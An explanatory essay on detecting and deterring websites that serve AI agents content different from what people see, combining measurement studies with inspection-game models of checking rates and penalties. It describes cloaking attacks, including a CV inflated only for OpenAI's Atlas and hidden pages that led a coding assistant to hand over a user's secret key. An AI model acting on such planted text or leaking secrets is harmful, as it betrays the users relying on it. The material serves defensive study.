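# Undeclared spot checks as a deterrent to web pages tailored for AI agents

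## What a declared agent is shown, and what a spot check tests

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, which often involves reading web pages and reporting or acting on what it finds. The large AI companies have many of their agents identify themselves to websites so that site owners can decide whether to let them in. A site can also use this information to show the agent a different page from the one it would show the person. An undeclared spot check tests for this by requesting a page at random, posing as an ordinary visitor, and comparing the result with what an agent received at the same address.

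A shopper might ask an agent whether a retailer's cheaper vacuum cleaner is good enough for a small flat. The agent requests the product page. The retailer's server detects that the request comes from an agent and returns text that plays down the cheaper model and recommends a more expensive one. Anyone who opens the same address in a browser gets the ordinary product page, without the recommendation. The shopper relies on the agent instead of opening the page, and buys the more expensive model. This is tailoring, which means serving a declared agent content that differs from what a person would get at the same address, beyond a change of format.

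### How the retailer's server recognises the agent

Web requests normally carry a User-Agent string, a line of text that identifies the program making the request. OpenAI publishes the string that ChatGPT sends when it opens a page in response to a user's question. The string contains the name ChatGPT-User and a link to a page about OpenAI's bots. Anthropic uses Claude-User for the same purpose, and Claude-Agent for the browsers it hosts so that Claude can complete tasks.

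Anyone can type in the string, so it doesn't prove who sent a request. Both companies therefore also publish the network addresses their bots use, which lets a server check whether a request labeled Claude-User came from Anthropic.

Signed requests are the newer method. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for site owners, describes three lines that the company's hosted browser adds to each request: a cryptographic signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the name of the signer. The site downloads OpenAI's public key and checks the signature against it. Nobody without the matching private key can produce a signature that passes. (The scheme, Web Bot Auth, is still a draft standard.)

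An agent's signature and its User-Agent string can identify different software. When the software developer Simon Willison inspected a visit from ChatGPT's agent, the User-Agent string identified it as Chrome, while the signature lines identified it as ChatGPT. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, part of a catalogue hosted at MIT, notes the same mismatch. This matters for designing a check because an agent that signs its requests has declared itself, even if its User-Agent string identifies it as Chrome.

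Servers treat a verified fetcher, an agent whose identity a site can confirm from its address or signature, differently from a client that only claims the same name. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, collected 180 pages whose servers refused the researchers' own client when it called itself Claude-User. Anthropic's real fetcher, which is verified, received 77% of the same pages. A retailer could show its sales text only to verified fetchers, and an investigator who just borrowed the name would never see it.

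### Why nobody notices

Site owners played a similar trick, called cloaking, on search engines. As Chen and colleagues point out, the person who clicked on the search result then saw the page and could notice the trick. But the vacuum cleaner shopper sees only the agent's answer.

JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents*, a plain summary of the software security company's research, explains that an agent also cannot know that another copy of the page exists, because it receives only one. Scanning the copy that people receive does not help, since it does not contain the altered text.

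Two demonstrations from 2025 showed that AI agents act on content served only to them. The first is *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the AI security company SPLX. The researchers invented a job and five applicants, put each applicant's CV on its own page, and had the server give AI agents an inflated version of one CV. OpenAI's Atlas browser ranked that applicant first, with 88 points out of 100. When the same model read the versions meant for people, it ranked her last, with 26. The second reading used downloaded files rather than live pages, which slightly weakens the comparison, but the other four applicants scored exactly the same both times, so the altered CV very probably explains the whole difference. In a companion test, people who visited a fictional designer's site saw an ordinary portfolio, while Atlas and other AI tools received a hostile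 profile and repeated it.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), the research behind JFrog's summary, tested a more dangerous attack. A test site showed people normal technical documentation but showed agents a page with a request for a secret key stored on the user's machine. The coding assistant Cursor handed over the key whether it ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper doesn't report how many trials were run, and all three models are now old. Newer ones may well refuse such a request.

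The shopping case does not depend on that kind of failure, though. The retailer's text contains no request that a careful model should refuse, and an agent does what the retailer wants just by summarising the text faithfully.

The evidence that such text changes answers is more modest. Chen and colleagues took instructions that real sites publish for AI systems, such as how to describe a company, and had six open-weight models answer shoppers' and visitors' questions with and without the instruction. Answers matched the instruction 56.9% of the time when it was present and 50.0% when it was removed. Warning the models that web content was untrusted left the gap almost unchanged, at 6.7 points. A seven-point shift would change few individual purchases, but it might still be valuable to a large retailer.

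### The pair of fetches

Neither the shopper nor the agent can detect tailoring from one copy of a page, so someone has to obtain a second. An undeclared spot check is a fetch, made at random, that looks like an ordinary visit. It provides a copy to compare with the one a declared agent gets from the same address at nearly the same time.

The software developer Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, made such comparisons by hand, requesting pages of the magazine TIME from one machine and changing only the User-Agent string. A request as Chrome returned a health article as a full web page of 303,235 bytes. The same request as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, returned 13,409 bytes of Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks), and as ChatGPT-User it returned an error. The content also differed for a list of the year's best inventions,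 where ClaudeBot's copy included a set of questions and answers promoting Ally Bank that did not appear in the copy for people.

These few requests turned up nearly every outcome that a checking programme has to tell apart. Applied to the retailer, they look like this:

| The declared agent gets | An ordinary visitor gets | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| An error or a block page | The product page | Refusal |
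| The product details as bare text | The same details with design and pictures | Change of format |
| Extra text for agents, which the site openly announces | The product page and the announcement | Disclosed difference |
| A recommendation of the dearer model | The product page without it | Tailoring |

Chen and colleagues found that refusal was far more common than altered content. Refusal may be unfair or inconvenient, but it doesn't deceive anyone, because the agent can detect that it has no page and tell the shopper.

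A change of format is harmless as long as the two versions have the same content, but they may not. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported how two search companies reacted to separate pages for AI systems. John Mueller of Google asked why such systems would "want to see a page that no user sees". Fabrice Canel of Microsoft's Bing said that versions without human readers are often neglected or broken, and added, "We'll crawl anyway to check similarity." If the retailer forgets to update a price in its bare-text version, the agent will quote the wrong one. Comparing a declared fetch with an undeclared one reveals the discrepancy but not whether anybody intended it, and the penalty should depend partly on intent.

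TIME's advertisements are harder to classify. They carry a "sponsored content" label, so an agent can learn that somebody paid for the text, but a person reading the ordinary page cannot learn that the text exists. The publisher's chief operating officer discussed the advertisements freely in Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. In the same article, Jonah Goodhart, whose company Mobian produces the pages, gave the commercial reasoning: "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT." Chen and colleagues, who found the same practice in their crawl, call it the clearest case of agent-targeted cloaking they observed.

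A difference is fully disclosed if the site announces it where human visitors can find it. Some sites come close with llms.txt, a file addressed to AI systems that anyone can open. About 70 of the sites that Chen and colleagues examined used the file to tell models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer, or which of its products to recommend. TIME's practice falls somewhere between full disclosure and the retailer's practice. A checking programme would do well to record such cases separately, because spot checks deter by threatening exposure, and a publisher whose sales staff already pitch the practice to advertisers has little to fear from that.

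Another limit is that the comparison tests only whether the site treats a declared agent differently. If the retailer printed its praise of the more expensive model on the page for everyone, the two copies would match and the retailer would pass. Such matches are not rare. Of 77 sites where Chen and colleagues' software picked out text that seemed to address AI systems, 76 served the same text to browsers.

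### What the check changes

If the company behind the shopper's agent sends one request in twenty undeclared, and the agent answers from the page it gets back, one shopper in twenty gets advice based on the human page. That is a small gain, and the other nineteen are no better off.

They benefit only through the second effect, on the retailer. Before the checks began, the retailer could be confident that no one would compare its two versions. Now any visit that looks like a person using a browser may be half of a comparison, and the retailer can't tell which visits are. Whether this makes it stop tailoring its pages depends on how likely discovery is and how much discovery would harm it.

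Zychlinski proposes a more sweeping remedy, in which agents vary their technical traits to blend in with human traffic. If every agent always did this well, sites could not single agents out for tailored pages. But site owners would also lose the ability to admit agents by name, charge them, or give them a lighter version of a page. Chen and colleagues also worry about this loss, and they want stronger proof of identity rather than less declaration. Spot checks are a compromise in which agents normally declare themselves and only occasionally visit undeclared.

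### Passing for an ordinary visit

A spot check assumes that the undeclared fetch looks ordinary, which takes more than copying Chrome's user-agent string. Chen and colleagues list four kinds of signal a server can use: the declared name and accompanying headers, the network address, the technical fingerprint of the connection and the browser, and behaviour over time. In their measurements, 10.4% of the sites that admitted a full Chrome browser refused a simple client that called itself Chrome on the same campus network.

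Agents leave traces even when they run a real browser. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined connection data with mouse and keyboard behaviour to tell six agents apart from one another, from people and from older crawlers with 100% accuracy. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) got nearly the same result for seven agents from typing, scrolling and mouse movements alone. Browser characteristics alone were less accurate. The commercial bot detection from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, caught only one of the seven agents.

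Both teams used their own test sites, and their agents mostly did not try to hide. The results are also more worrying for an agent that fills in an order form than for a spot check, which may load only one page. A single page load gives the retailer an IP address and a connection fingerprint, but very little behaviour to analyse.

If the retailer's server recognises the undeclared visitor as an agent, it can serve that visitor the sales text too. The two copies then match, and the checker wrongly records the site as honest.

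### Who can run the checks

The agent's vendor is the obvious candidate to run spot checks, because only the vendor can send a genuine declared request, with the right address and signature. Chen and colleagues recommend that answer engines also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the copy served to their agent. The vendor needs to send this second request through connections that site owners do not associate with it, because its published addresses would identify it whatever the User-Agent string.

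An independent auditor, by contrast, can make undeclared requests with little time and equipment but cannot make a vendor's declared ones. Chen and colleagues ran their browsers from a university, a home line and a data centre, and covered 19,678 pages from the university in about two hours on one machine. But they could not send requests from a vendor's addresses or sign them as a vendor. For 326 pages, they got round this by asking Claude, through its ordinary product, to fetch them. A regulator would face the same technical limit unless it could get vendors to make declared requests on its behalf.

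Volunteers could supply the human half from their own browsers, for example through an extension that saves the page they are looking at. They need no disguise because they are people. However, the retailer's page may greet the volunteer by name, show a basket, or offer a discount for past purchases. The software would have to remove all of that before anyone else saw the copy, both to protect the volunteer's privacy and because it has nothing to do with agents. The declared fetch would also have to follow within moments, before prices or stock changed. A vendor that paired its own declared requests with copies from such volunteers would have the most convincing form of both halves.

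## Why a random check can deter: the inspection game

The retailer with the vacuum cleaners has to decide whether the extra sales are worth the risk of discovery, and whoever runs the spot checks has to decide whether a check is worth its cost. Each decision depends on the other. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which one party decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check.

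### The one-day game

The simplest version lasts one day and has two players, a site and an auditor. The site either tailors its page for declared agents or serves everyone the same content. The auditor either checks the site or does not. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

A site that tailors gains g for the day. If the auditor checks it, the check exposes the tailoring with chance q, and the site then loses F. A check costs the auditor c, and exposing a tailoring site is worth b to the auditor, perhaps as a fee or as good publicity. Suppose that g is 1,000 dollars, F is 100,000, q is 0.5, c is 1 and b is 200. These figures are invented, but fetching a page really is cheap, and a public scandal can cost a large retailer a great deal. The average results are then:

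| | The auditor checks | The auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| The site tailors | Site: 1,000 − 0.5 × 100,000 = −49,000. Auditor: 0.5 × 200 − 1 = 99 | Site: 1,000. Auditor: 0 |
| The site is honest | Site: 0. Auditor: −1 | Site: 0. Auditor: 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor never checked, the site would tailor every day. Checking would then earn the auditor $99 a day on average, so it would start to check every day. The site would then stop tailoring. Each check would now waste a dollar, so the auditor would stop checking, and the site would start tailoring again.

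The way out is for both players to choose at random, with the right probabilities. Let a be the checking rate, the probability that the auditor checks the site on a given day. Tailoring then earns the site, on average,

g − aqF

while honesty earns it nothing. If this expression is positive the site should always tailor, and if it is negative the site should never do so. The site is willing to mix only if the expression is exactly zero, which gives

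a = g/(qF) = 1,000/50,000 = 2%.

The auditor's side works the same way. Let t be the probability that the site tailors on a given day. A check earns the auditor tqb − c on average, and not checking earns nothing. The auditor is willing to mix only if

t = c/(qb) = 1/100 = 1%.

When the auditor checks on 2% of days and the site tailors on 1% of days, neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. This is the game's only equilibrium, as long as two conditions hold. The expected penalty qF must exceed g, because otherwise even daily checks would not deter the site. The value qb must exceed c, because otherwise the auditor would lose money even by checking a site it knew to be tailoring.

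Over a year, the auditor checks about seven times and the site tailors on about four days. A check coincides with tailoring on one day in 5,000 and exposes it half the time, so the auditor catches this site about once in 27 years. The threat still matters because each day of tailoring carries a 1% chance of losing 100,000 dollars, and that expected loss exactly cancels the 1,000 dollars gained. The auditor also breaks even, since one check in 200 leads to an exposure worth 200 dollars.

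### Whether a larger penalty helps

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard argument for larger penalties in 1968. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes Becker's offender as comparing the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. For the retailer, these are g and aqF. An authority can make aqF large with many checks and a small penalty or with few checks and a large one. Checks use resources, while a fine mostly moves money between parties, so deterring with few checks and a large penalty takes fewer resources.

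Taken to its limit, the argument implies that fines should be as large as possible. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) lists the reasons economists have since given for setting them lower. Offenders differ in wealth and in their fear of risk, they spend money on avoiding detection, fines are costly to collect, and a punishment should fit the offence.

Becker's authority sets the checking rate and the penalty separately, but in the inspection game the auditor reacts to the penalty, so a larger penalty has a different effect. If the penalty F doubles to 200,000, the equilibrium checking rate halves from 2% to 1%. The site still tailors on 1% of days, because the formula for its tailoring rate, c/(qb), does not include F, so the larger penalty does not help shoppers.

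The political scientist Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew this conclusion about crime in general. A person without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because the weather doesn't respond to anyone's plans. A driver who wants to speed can't treat the chance of being caught that way, because the police do respond. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating such an opponent like the weather, and argued the point further in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990).

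The same logic applies to every number in the game, as changing them one at a time shows:

| Change from the original example | Days with a check | Days with tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% |
| Penalty F doubles | 1% | 1% |
| Site's gain g doubles | 4% | 1% |
| Cost of a check c halves | 2% | 0.5% |
| Value of an exposure b doubles | 2% | 0.5% |
| Exposure chance q doubles, to certainty | 1% | 0.5% |

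Each side's payoffs affect only the other side's behaviour. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) calls this the strategic incentive effect. The chance that a check exposes tailoring is the exception because it matters to both sides. If the auditor disguises its undeclared fetches better, it can check less often, and sites also tailor less.

Tsebelis's claim drew objections at once. William Bianco wanted a repeated game instead of a single round, and Peter Ordeshook said that two players were too few and that the argument contained technical errors (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). Tsebelis answered in *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) with two richer models, one in which each side was unsure about the other and one in which the players had more options. In both, penalties again changed only what the police did.

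A stronger objection for spot checks is that the paradox requires b to stay the same when F rises, and often it won't. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent, and gives tax evasion as a clear case. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) models a version of the game in which the inspector keeps the fine, and there a larger fine does reduce violations. The same would happen with the retailer if the auditor's reward were a fixed share of the penalty, which in the example is 0.2%. Doubling F would then also double b, and tailoring would fall from 1% of days to 0.5%. Even an auditor that receives no money might gain more when F is larger, since a bigger scandal brings it more attention.

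Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox in a laboratory in Leipzig with 196 people. Half of them could steal from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points on each inspection and received 10 if it caught a thief. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the others, and half of the groups started with the high penalty. In equilibrium, people should have stolen half the time under both penalties, while the inspection rate should have dropped from 83% under the low penalty to 20% under the high one.

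Inspections fell under the higher penalty, but by much less than the theory predicted, and thefts fell too. In Rauhut and Junker's explanation, the inspectors kept checking more than the theory required, so stealing became a bad bet and people did less of it.

In a newer experiment, enforcers did the opposite of what Tsebelis predicted. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 online participants into groups of three. One member could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose the chance of detection, at a cost. Enforcers picked higher detection chances for higher penalties when a person had deliberately chosen the penalty, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. Taking was less common when the penalty was higher.

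This is weaker evidence against the paradox than the Leipzig result, because enforcers earned nothing for catching an offender and so had no equivalent of b. Few people chose the highest penalties, which also weakens the evidence. Still, larger penalties reduced offending in both experiments. A retailer with a team of analysts may come closer to the theory than volunteers in a laboratory, but it matters more whether the auditor reduces its checks when the penalty rises.

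### Announcing the rate and keeping to it

An auditor can prevent that by fixing its checking rate in advance. If it had kept checking on 2% of days after the penalty doubled, the site would have lost an average of 1,000 dollars a day by tailoring, and would have stopped. With the rate fixed, Becker's argument holds again.

Commitment also works with the original penalty. Suppose the auditor announces that it will check on 2.1% of days, and the site believes it. A day of tailoring brings in 1,000 dollars and costs 1,050 in expected penalties, so the site does better by being honest every day. Lowering the rate to 1.9% removes less than one check a year on average, but it cuts the expected penalty to 950 dollars, so the site does better by tailoring every day.

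This idea came from work on arms control. In the 1960s the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an inspector with fewer inspections than periods to cover, facing an opponent who can count the visits and wants to break a treaty once. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, generalises Dresher's game and gives the inspector's best strategy. With two periods, one inspection and a penalty as large as the gain from cheating, the inspector should use the inspection in the first period only a third of the time, because the opponent can then cheat freely in the second.

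In Michael Maschler's 1966 version, the inspector moves first by announcing a random inspection plan and committing to it, which is called inspector leadership. Economists call this kind of game a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. As von Stengel explains, an inspector is well placed to lead, while a violator can hardly announce a plan to break the rules. The inspector commits to essentially the same inspection probabilities as in the game without an announcement, but the opponent now obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

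When the inspections run out, the inspected party violates in every remaining period. A site's operator can't tell when undeclared spot checks will run out, because the operator can't count them. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) models such "silent" inspections, which the inspected party doesn't notice unless the inspector raises a false alarm.

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys a field whose applications had by then extended well beyond arms control to any area with compulsory inspections. The survey ends with leadership, which it presents as a natural fit for inspection problems.

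But commitment does not always benefit the auditor. In the one-day game, an auditor that checks on 2.1% of days and catches nobody loses about two cents a day, while in the equilibrium without an announcement it breaks even. An auditor that cares only about its catches would therefore prefer that some tailoring continue. This is why Von Stengel's result requires that the inspector prefer the other side to obey at the equilibrium checking rate.

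The condition is easy to meet if tailoring harms the auditor or the people it works for. Let h be the harm in dollars from one day of tailoring, whether or not a check exposes it. In the equilibrium without an announcement, the site tailors on 1% of days, causing an average harm of 0.01h a day. The announced rate removes that harm and costs 0.021 dollars a day, so committing to it is worthwhile whenever h exceeds 2.10 dollars. A retailer that gains 1,000 dollars a day by misleading shoppers almost certainly does them more than 2.10 dollars of harm a day.

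### Who would keep checking honest sites

If the announcement works, later checks will find no tailoring. The auditor could then skip its checks on any single day and save money without losing anything. But if site operators expect it to skip checks, they will start tailoring pages again. The announcement therefore deters them only if they believe the auditor will keep paying for checks that find nothing.

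This is hard for an organisation whose funders judge it by how many offenders it catches. Buechel and Muehlheusser analyse the case in which an authority hires an inspector and sees only that number. The number may be small because strict checks have deterred most people from offending, or because lax checks have missed most offenders.

This example applies their model to spot checks, using invented numbers. There are 20,000 sites, whose gains from tailoring are spread evenly between 0 and 2,000 dollars a day. The penalty is still 100,000 dollars, and the chance of exposure is still one half. A site tailors if its gain exceeds the expected penalty.

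| Announced checking rate | Checks per day | Sites that tailor | Exposures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 75% | 75 |
| 2% | 400 | 50% | 100 |
| 3% | 600 | 25% | 75 |
| 4% | 800 | None | 0 |

An auditor that checks 1% of sites reports as many exposures as one that checks 3%, for a third of the cost. This is because more sites tailor their pages when checks are rarer. If the funder rewards only exposures, the auditor will never check more than 2% of sites, however generous the reward, and at that rate half of the sites still tailor their pages. At 4%, no sites do, so the auditor has no exposures to report.

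A larger penalty does not solve this. If the penalty F doubles, exposures peak at a checking rate of 1%, at which half the sites still tailor. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that with other distributions of gains, a larger penalty can even increase offending.

That result assumes that the funder cannot see how much checking goes on. Automated web checks have an advantage over police patrols here because every fetch can leave a dated record. The funder can therefore pay for completed comparisons instead of exposures and inspect a sample of the records. It can also set up a few tailored test sites without telling the auditor where they are. If the auditor detects the tailoring on about half of the test sites it checks, the chance that a check exposes a tailored site is still about 0.5, even if every real site was honest that year.

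Convincing the sites is harder. Maschler's inspector uses a "roulette wheel" with probabilities that the other side can verify. If an auditor of websites published its schedule afterwards, a site could look up the times in its server logs, find the undeclared visits and learn to recognise later ones. It would be safer to let a trusted outsider count the checks and publish only the total.

The announced rate also has to account for the review that follows a fetch. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to flag violations, and find that partial investment can produce congestion instead of deterrence. The problem is worst when the flags need human review and reviewers are scarce. An auditor that fetches pages from 2% of sites a day but reviews only half of the suspicious pairs effectively checks 1%.

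The agent's vendor is technically best placed to run checks, but its incentives are mixed. It has a reason to care about h because it wants users to trust its agent's answers. However, it also needs websites to let the agent in, and a retailer it has embarrassed could refuse. A retailer that buys advertising from the vendor could also take that business elsewhere.

In the game, such losses reduce b. If exposing a site is worth only 50 dollars to the vendor after subtracting the cost of angering the site, the equilibrium rate of tailoring rises from 1% to 4%. If it is worth less than 2 dollars, the vendor has no reason to check, and sites can tailor every day. A vendor could also compare the two copies, answer from the human one and never report the site. That would protect the shopper in that conversation, but the retailer would face no penalty.

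It is therefore doubtful that a vendor acting alone can commit to checking, particularly if it sells advertising to the sites it checks. Its promise would be more credible if an outside body drew the list of pages, ordered the vendor to send the declared requests and decided what to publish. A regulator could do this, with a minimum rate of checks set by law, although a legislature could still cut its budget after a few years in which the checks found little. A consumer organisation has less to fear from retailers, but may find it harder to raise money for checks that find nothing.

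Some auditors may need no outside pressure. Buechel and Muehlheusser also consider an inspector who personally wants less crime. If this motive is strong enough, the inspector checks intensively without a reward for catches. Adding a reward then makes matters worse, because the inspector checks less in order to have more offenders to catch. A funder who finds such an auditor should not pay it per exposure.

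### What the site has to know

The equilibrium without an announcement rests on strong assumptions about both players. The site has to work out what checks cost the auditor and how much the auditor gains from an exposure, and then tailor its pages on exactly 1% of days. It has no reason of its own to choose 1%, since at a checking rate of 2% it earns the same on average whatever it does. Kolokoltsov and colleagues drop these assumptions and study a large population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing better. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, likewise models one patient inspector facing many short-sighted offenders of limited rationality.

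If the auditor announces the rate of checks, the site only has to compare its gain with the expected penalty, and can ignore the auditor's motives. But it still has to know the rate, and undeclared checks are designed so that the site cannot observe them. With one exposure in 10,000 days, it would also learn almost nothing about the rate from its own experience.

People are poor at guessing a hidden checking rate. In the Red Cross experiment, potential takers saw the penalty but not the chance of detection, and were paid for guessing that chance correctly. Their average guess hardly changed with the penalty, even in the versions where enforcers did check more when penalties were higher. Depending on the version, between 28% and 42% of them picked the right value out of five, compared with 20% expected from blind guessing. An auditor therefore can't rely on a heavy penalty to make sites think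 it checks often.

Announcements seem to work better. In a review of criminological research, Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) report that people adjust their estimates of the risk slowly, but that media reports and official statements can shift them. People also tend to overestimate the risk, which gives an authority a reason not to disclose it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naive Offenders* (Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser, 2019), an authority that faces mostly naive offenders does best to check rarely and not correct their exaggerated fears. Large retailers are unlikely to stay naive for long, since they can share information and hire people who study bot traffic.

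The calculation also assumes that the site cares only about average gains and losses. A cautious retailer might stop tailoring at a checking rate below 2%, because it gives a possible scandal more weight than an average would. A retailer close to bankruptcy might keep tailoring well above that rate, because it could never pay the full 100,000 dollars.

The one-day game assumes that a check never penalizes an honest site. If a check wrongly accuses an honest site one time in ten, with the same penalty, deterrence depends on how much cheating raises the risk of being penalized when checked, which is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The auditor then has to check on 2.5% of days instead of 2% to make honesty the better choice.

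## How often to check and how large the penalty must be

A retailer that gets away with tailoring today can do it again tomorrow, which the one-day inspection game leaves out. One might expect the prospect of many profitable days to call for more checks than a single day does. It doesn't, provided the penalty follows soon after the discovery. (The dollar amounts and rates below are illustrations, unless they come with a named study.)

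### Tailoring until a check exposes it

Take a site that plans to tailor every day until a check exposes it, then pay the penalty and serve honest pages from then on. The auditor has announced a checking rate a and keeps to it. Let V be the value of this plan to the site at the start of a day, compared with honesty, which is worth zero. Let d be the value today of a dollar that arrives tomorrow, which is slightly less than 1. Then

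V = g − aqF + d(1 − aq)V

The first two terms are today's gain and today's expected penalty. The last term is the value of carrying on tomorrow, which the site can do only if today passes without exposure. Solving for V gives

V = (g − aqF) / (1 − d(1 − aq))

The denominator is always positive, so V is positive only when g exceeds aqF. Tailoring stops paying once the checking rate reaches

a = g/(qF)

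which is also the threshold in the one-day game. At that rate a day of tailoring is worth nothing on average, and so are all the later days, so the future doesn't tip the decision either way.

The penalty must at least equal what the site earns, on average, before a check exposes it. Exposure takes 1/(aq) days on average. If the site gains 1,000 dollars a day, each check has a 0.5 chance of exposing it, and the auditor checks on 2% of days, the site lasts 100 days on average and earns 100,000 dollars. A penalty of 100,000 dollars takes all of it. If the auditor checks on only 1% of days, the site lasts 200 days on average, earns 200,000 dollars and keeps half after the same penalty.

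Delay therefore raises the rate needed to deter the site. If the site keeps tailoring its pages for 30 days while reviewers argue over the evidence, it earns another 30,000 dollars, and the required rate rises from 2% to about 2.9%.

Von Stengel's inspection game also ends with the first detected violation, on the grounds that a known violator comes under much tighter surveillance. The violator keeps the rewards of earlier undetected violations, but the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many there were. The formula above does not depend on that number either, so an auditor can set its checking rate without knowing how long a site has been tailoring its pages.

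For a site that gains 1,000 dollars a day, the formula gives these rates:

| Penalty F | Checks needed if q = 0.5 | Checks needed if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | One in 500 days | One in 50 days |
| 100,000 | One in 50 days | One in 5 days |
| 10,000 | One in 5 days | About two a day |

Some sites have almost nothing to lose. A throwaway domain full of invented reviews might cost 50 dollars to replace. If it earns 200 dollars a day, its owner still makes 150 dollars a day when a daily check catches it every time, so daily checks can't deter it. To make the site unprofitable, someone would have to get the domain blocked within six hours of an agent's first visit. That would be filtering, which doesn't depend on the owner fearing a penalty.

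### What makes up the exposure chance

The table shows that a tenfold drop in q costs as much as a tenfold drop in the penalty. It is worth taking q apart, because an auditor has more control over it than over F. A check exposes a tailoring site only if three things happen:

q = (chance that the undeclared fetch passes for a person) × (chance that the declared fetch receives the tailored page) × (chance that the comparison notices the difference)

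The first factor depends on the disguise. A server that detects it may refuse the request or quietly return the agents' page. The second outcome is more worrying, because a refusal at least shows the auditor that the disguise failed. Chen and colleagues found that 12.9% of sites refused a headless browser (a real browser running without a window) even though it identified itself as Chrome. Their figures can't show how often a server detects a disguised visitor but still serves it a page.

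An outside auditor does worst on the second factor because it can't pose as a verified fetcher. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their counts of altered pages as lower bounds.

The third factor is less of a problem. Chen and colleagues' method found 97% of the changes they planted in test pages. Cruder versions, such as one that used a single browser fetch as its reference, found 77%. The method reads only text, so it would miss a price that the retailer changed inside an image.

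Here is how the three factors might combine for two auditors facing the same retailer, with g at 1,000 and F at 100,000:

| | Agent's vendor | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared fetch passes for a person | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Declared fetch receives the tailored page | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Comparison notices | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Exposure chance q | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Checks needed | One in 68 days | One in 7 days |

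The figures in the outside auditor's column are too optimistic, because 0.1 is an average over many sites and the auditor fails at the same sites on every check. If nine retailers in ten show their sales text only to verified fetchers, the auditor will miss those nine however often it checks. Each retailer knows how its own server works, so those nine also know they won't be caught. The q in the formula should be the value for an individual site, which is zero for each of them.

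The same problem can affect a vendor whose undeclared fetches all come from one network and one browser. Once a server learns to recognise that combination, it will detect every check. If an auditor varies its networks and browsers, checks will fail occasionally on all sites instead of always failing on some, and more frequent checks can make up for occasional failures.

How the auditor picks pages also affects how often it must check. A retailer with 50,000 product pages could tailor only the 1,000 that agents open most. If those pages draw 60% of agents' visits, the retailer keeps about 600 of its 1,000 dollars a day. An auditor that picks pages from the whole catalogue with equal probability will land on a tailored page only 2% of the time, so it would have to check on 60% of days instead of 2%. If it picks pages in proportion to agents' visits, it will land on a tailored page 60% of the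 time, and checking on 2% of days is enough again.

A vendor can do this easily because it records every page its agents open. It could even sample visits to check instead of using a daily rate. At one check per 250,000 visits, a retailer that receives 5,000 agent visits a day would be checked on 2% of days. A busier site, which has more to gain from tailoring, would get more checks.

### Tailoring only some of the visits

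A cautious retailer might show its sales text to only one agent in ten, hoping that a check will probably miss it. If it tailors a randomly chosen share s of visits, its gain falls from g to sg. The chance that a check coincides with a tailored visit is also multiplied by s, so the expected penalty falls from aqF to aqsF. The two still balance at a = g/(qF), so tailoring fewer visits gives the retailer no advantage.

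This changes if the auditor needs more than one sighting. A publisher accused on the strength of a single pair of pages can blame a caching error or an experiment that happened to be running, so an auditor might accuse a site only after two independent comparisons have both shown tailoring. Let each check now consist of two such comparisons, and let q be the chance that both succeed against a site that tailors every visit. Against a site that tailors a share s, the chance is qs². The gain still falls only in proportion to s, so tailoring stops paying at

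a = sg/(qs²F) = g/(qsF)

For s = 0.1 this is ten times the original rate, or a check on 20% of days instead of 2%.

The retailer can also adjust s to the rate the auditor announces. At a 2% rate, it does best to tailor half of its visits, which earns it 250 dollars a day after expected penalties. At a 20% rate, it does best to tailor one visit in 20, which earns it 25 dollars a day. More checking reduces tailoring but never quite eliminates it, and at some point the remaining harm is too small to justify the cost of checking more.

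A cheaper approach is for the auditor to make single comparisons at the normal rate and follow up with many more only on sites where one shows tailoring. If the retailer tailors one visit in ten and each comparison catches a tailored visit half the time, each follow-up has a 5% chance of detecting tailoring, and 45 follow-ups give a 90% chance of detecting it a second time. The retailer's risk is then almost proportional to s again, and a checking rate of about 2.2% is enough. Few sites would trigger follow-ups, so they would add little to the total cost. The auditor has to spread them over time and across networks, since 45 similar visits in an afternoon would make the retailer suspicious.

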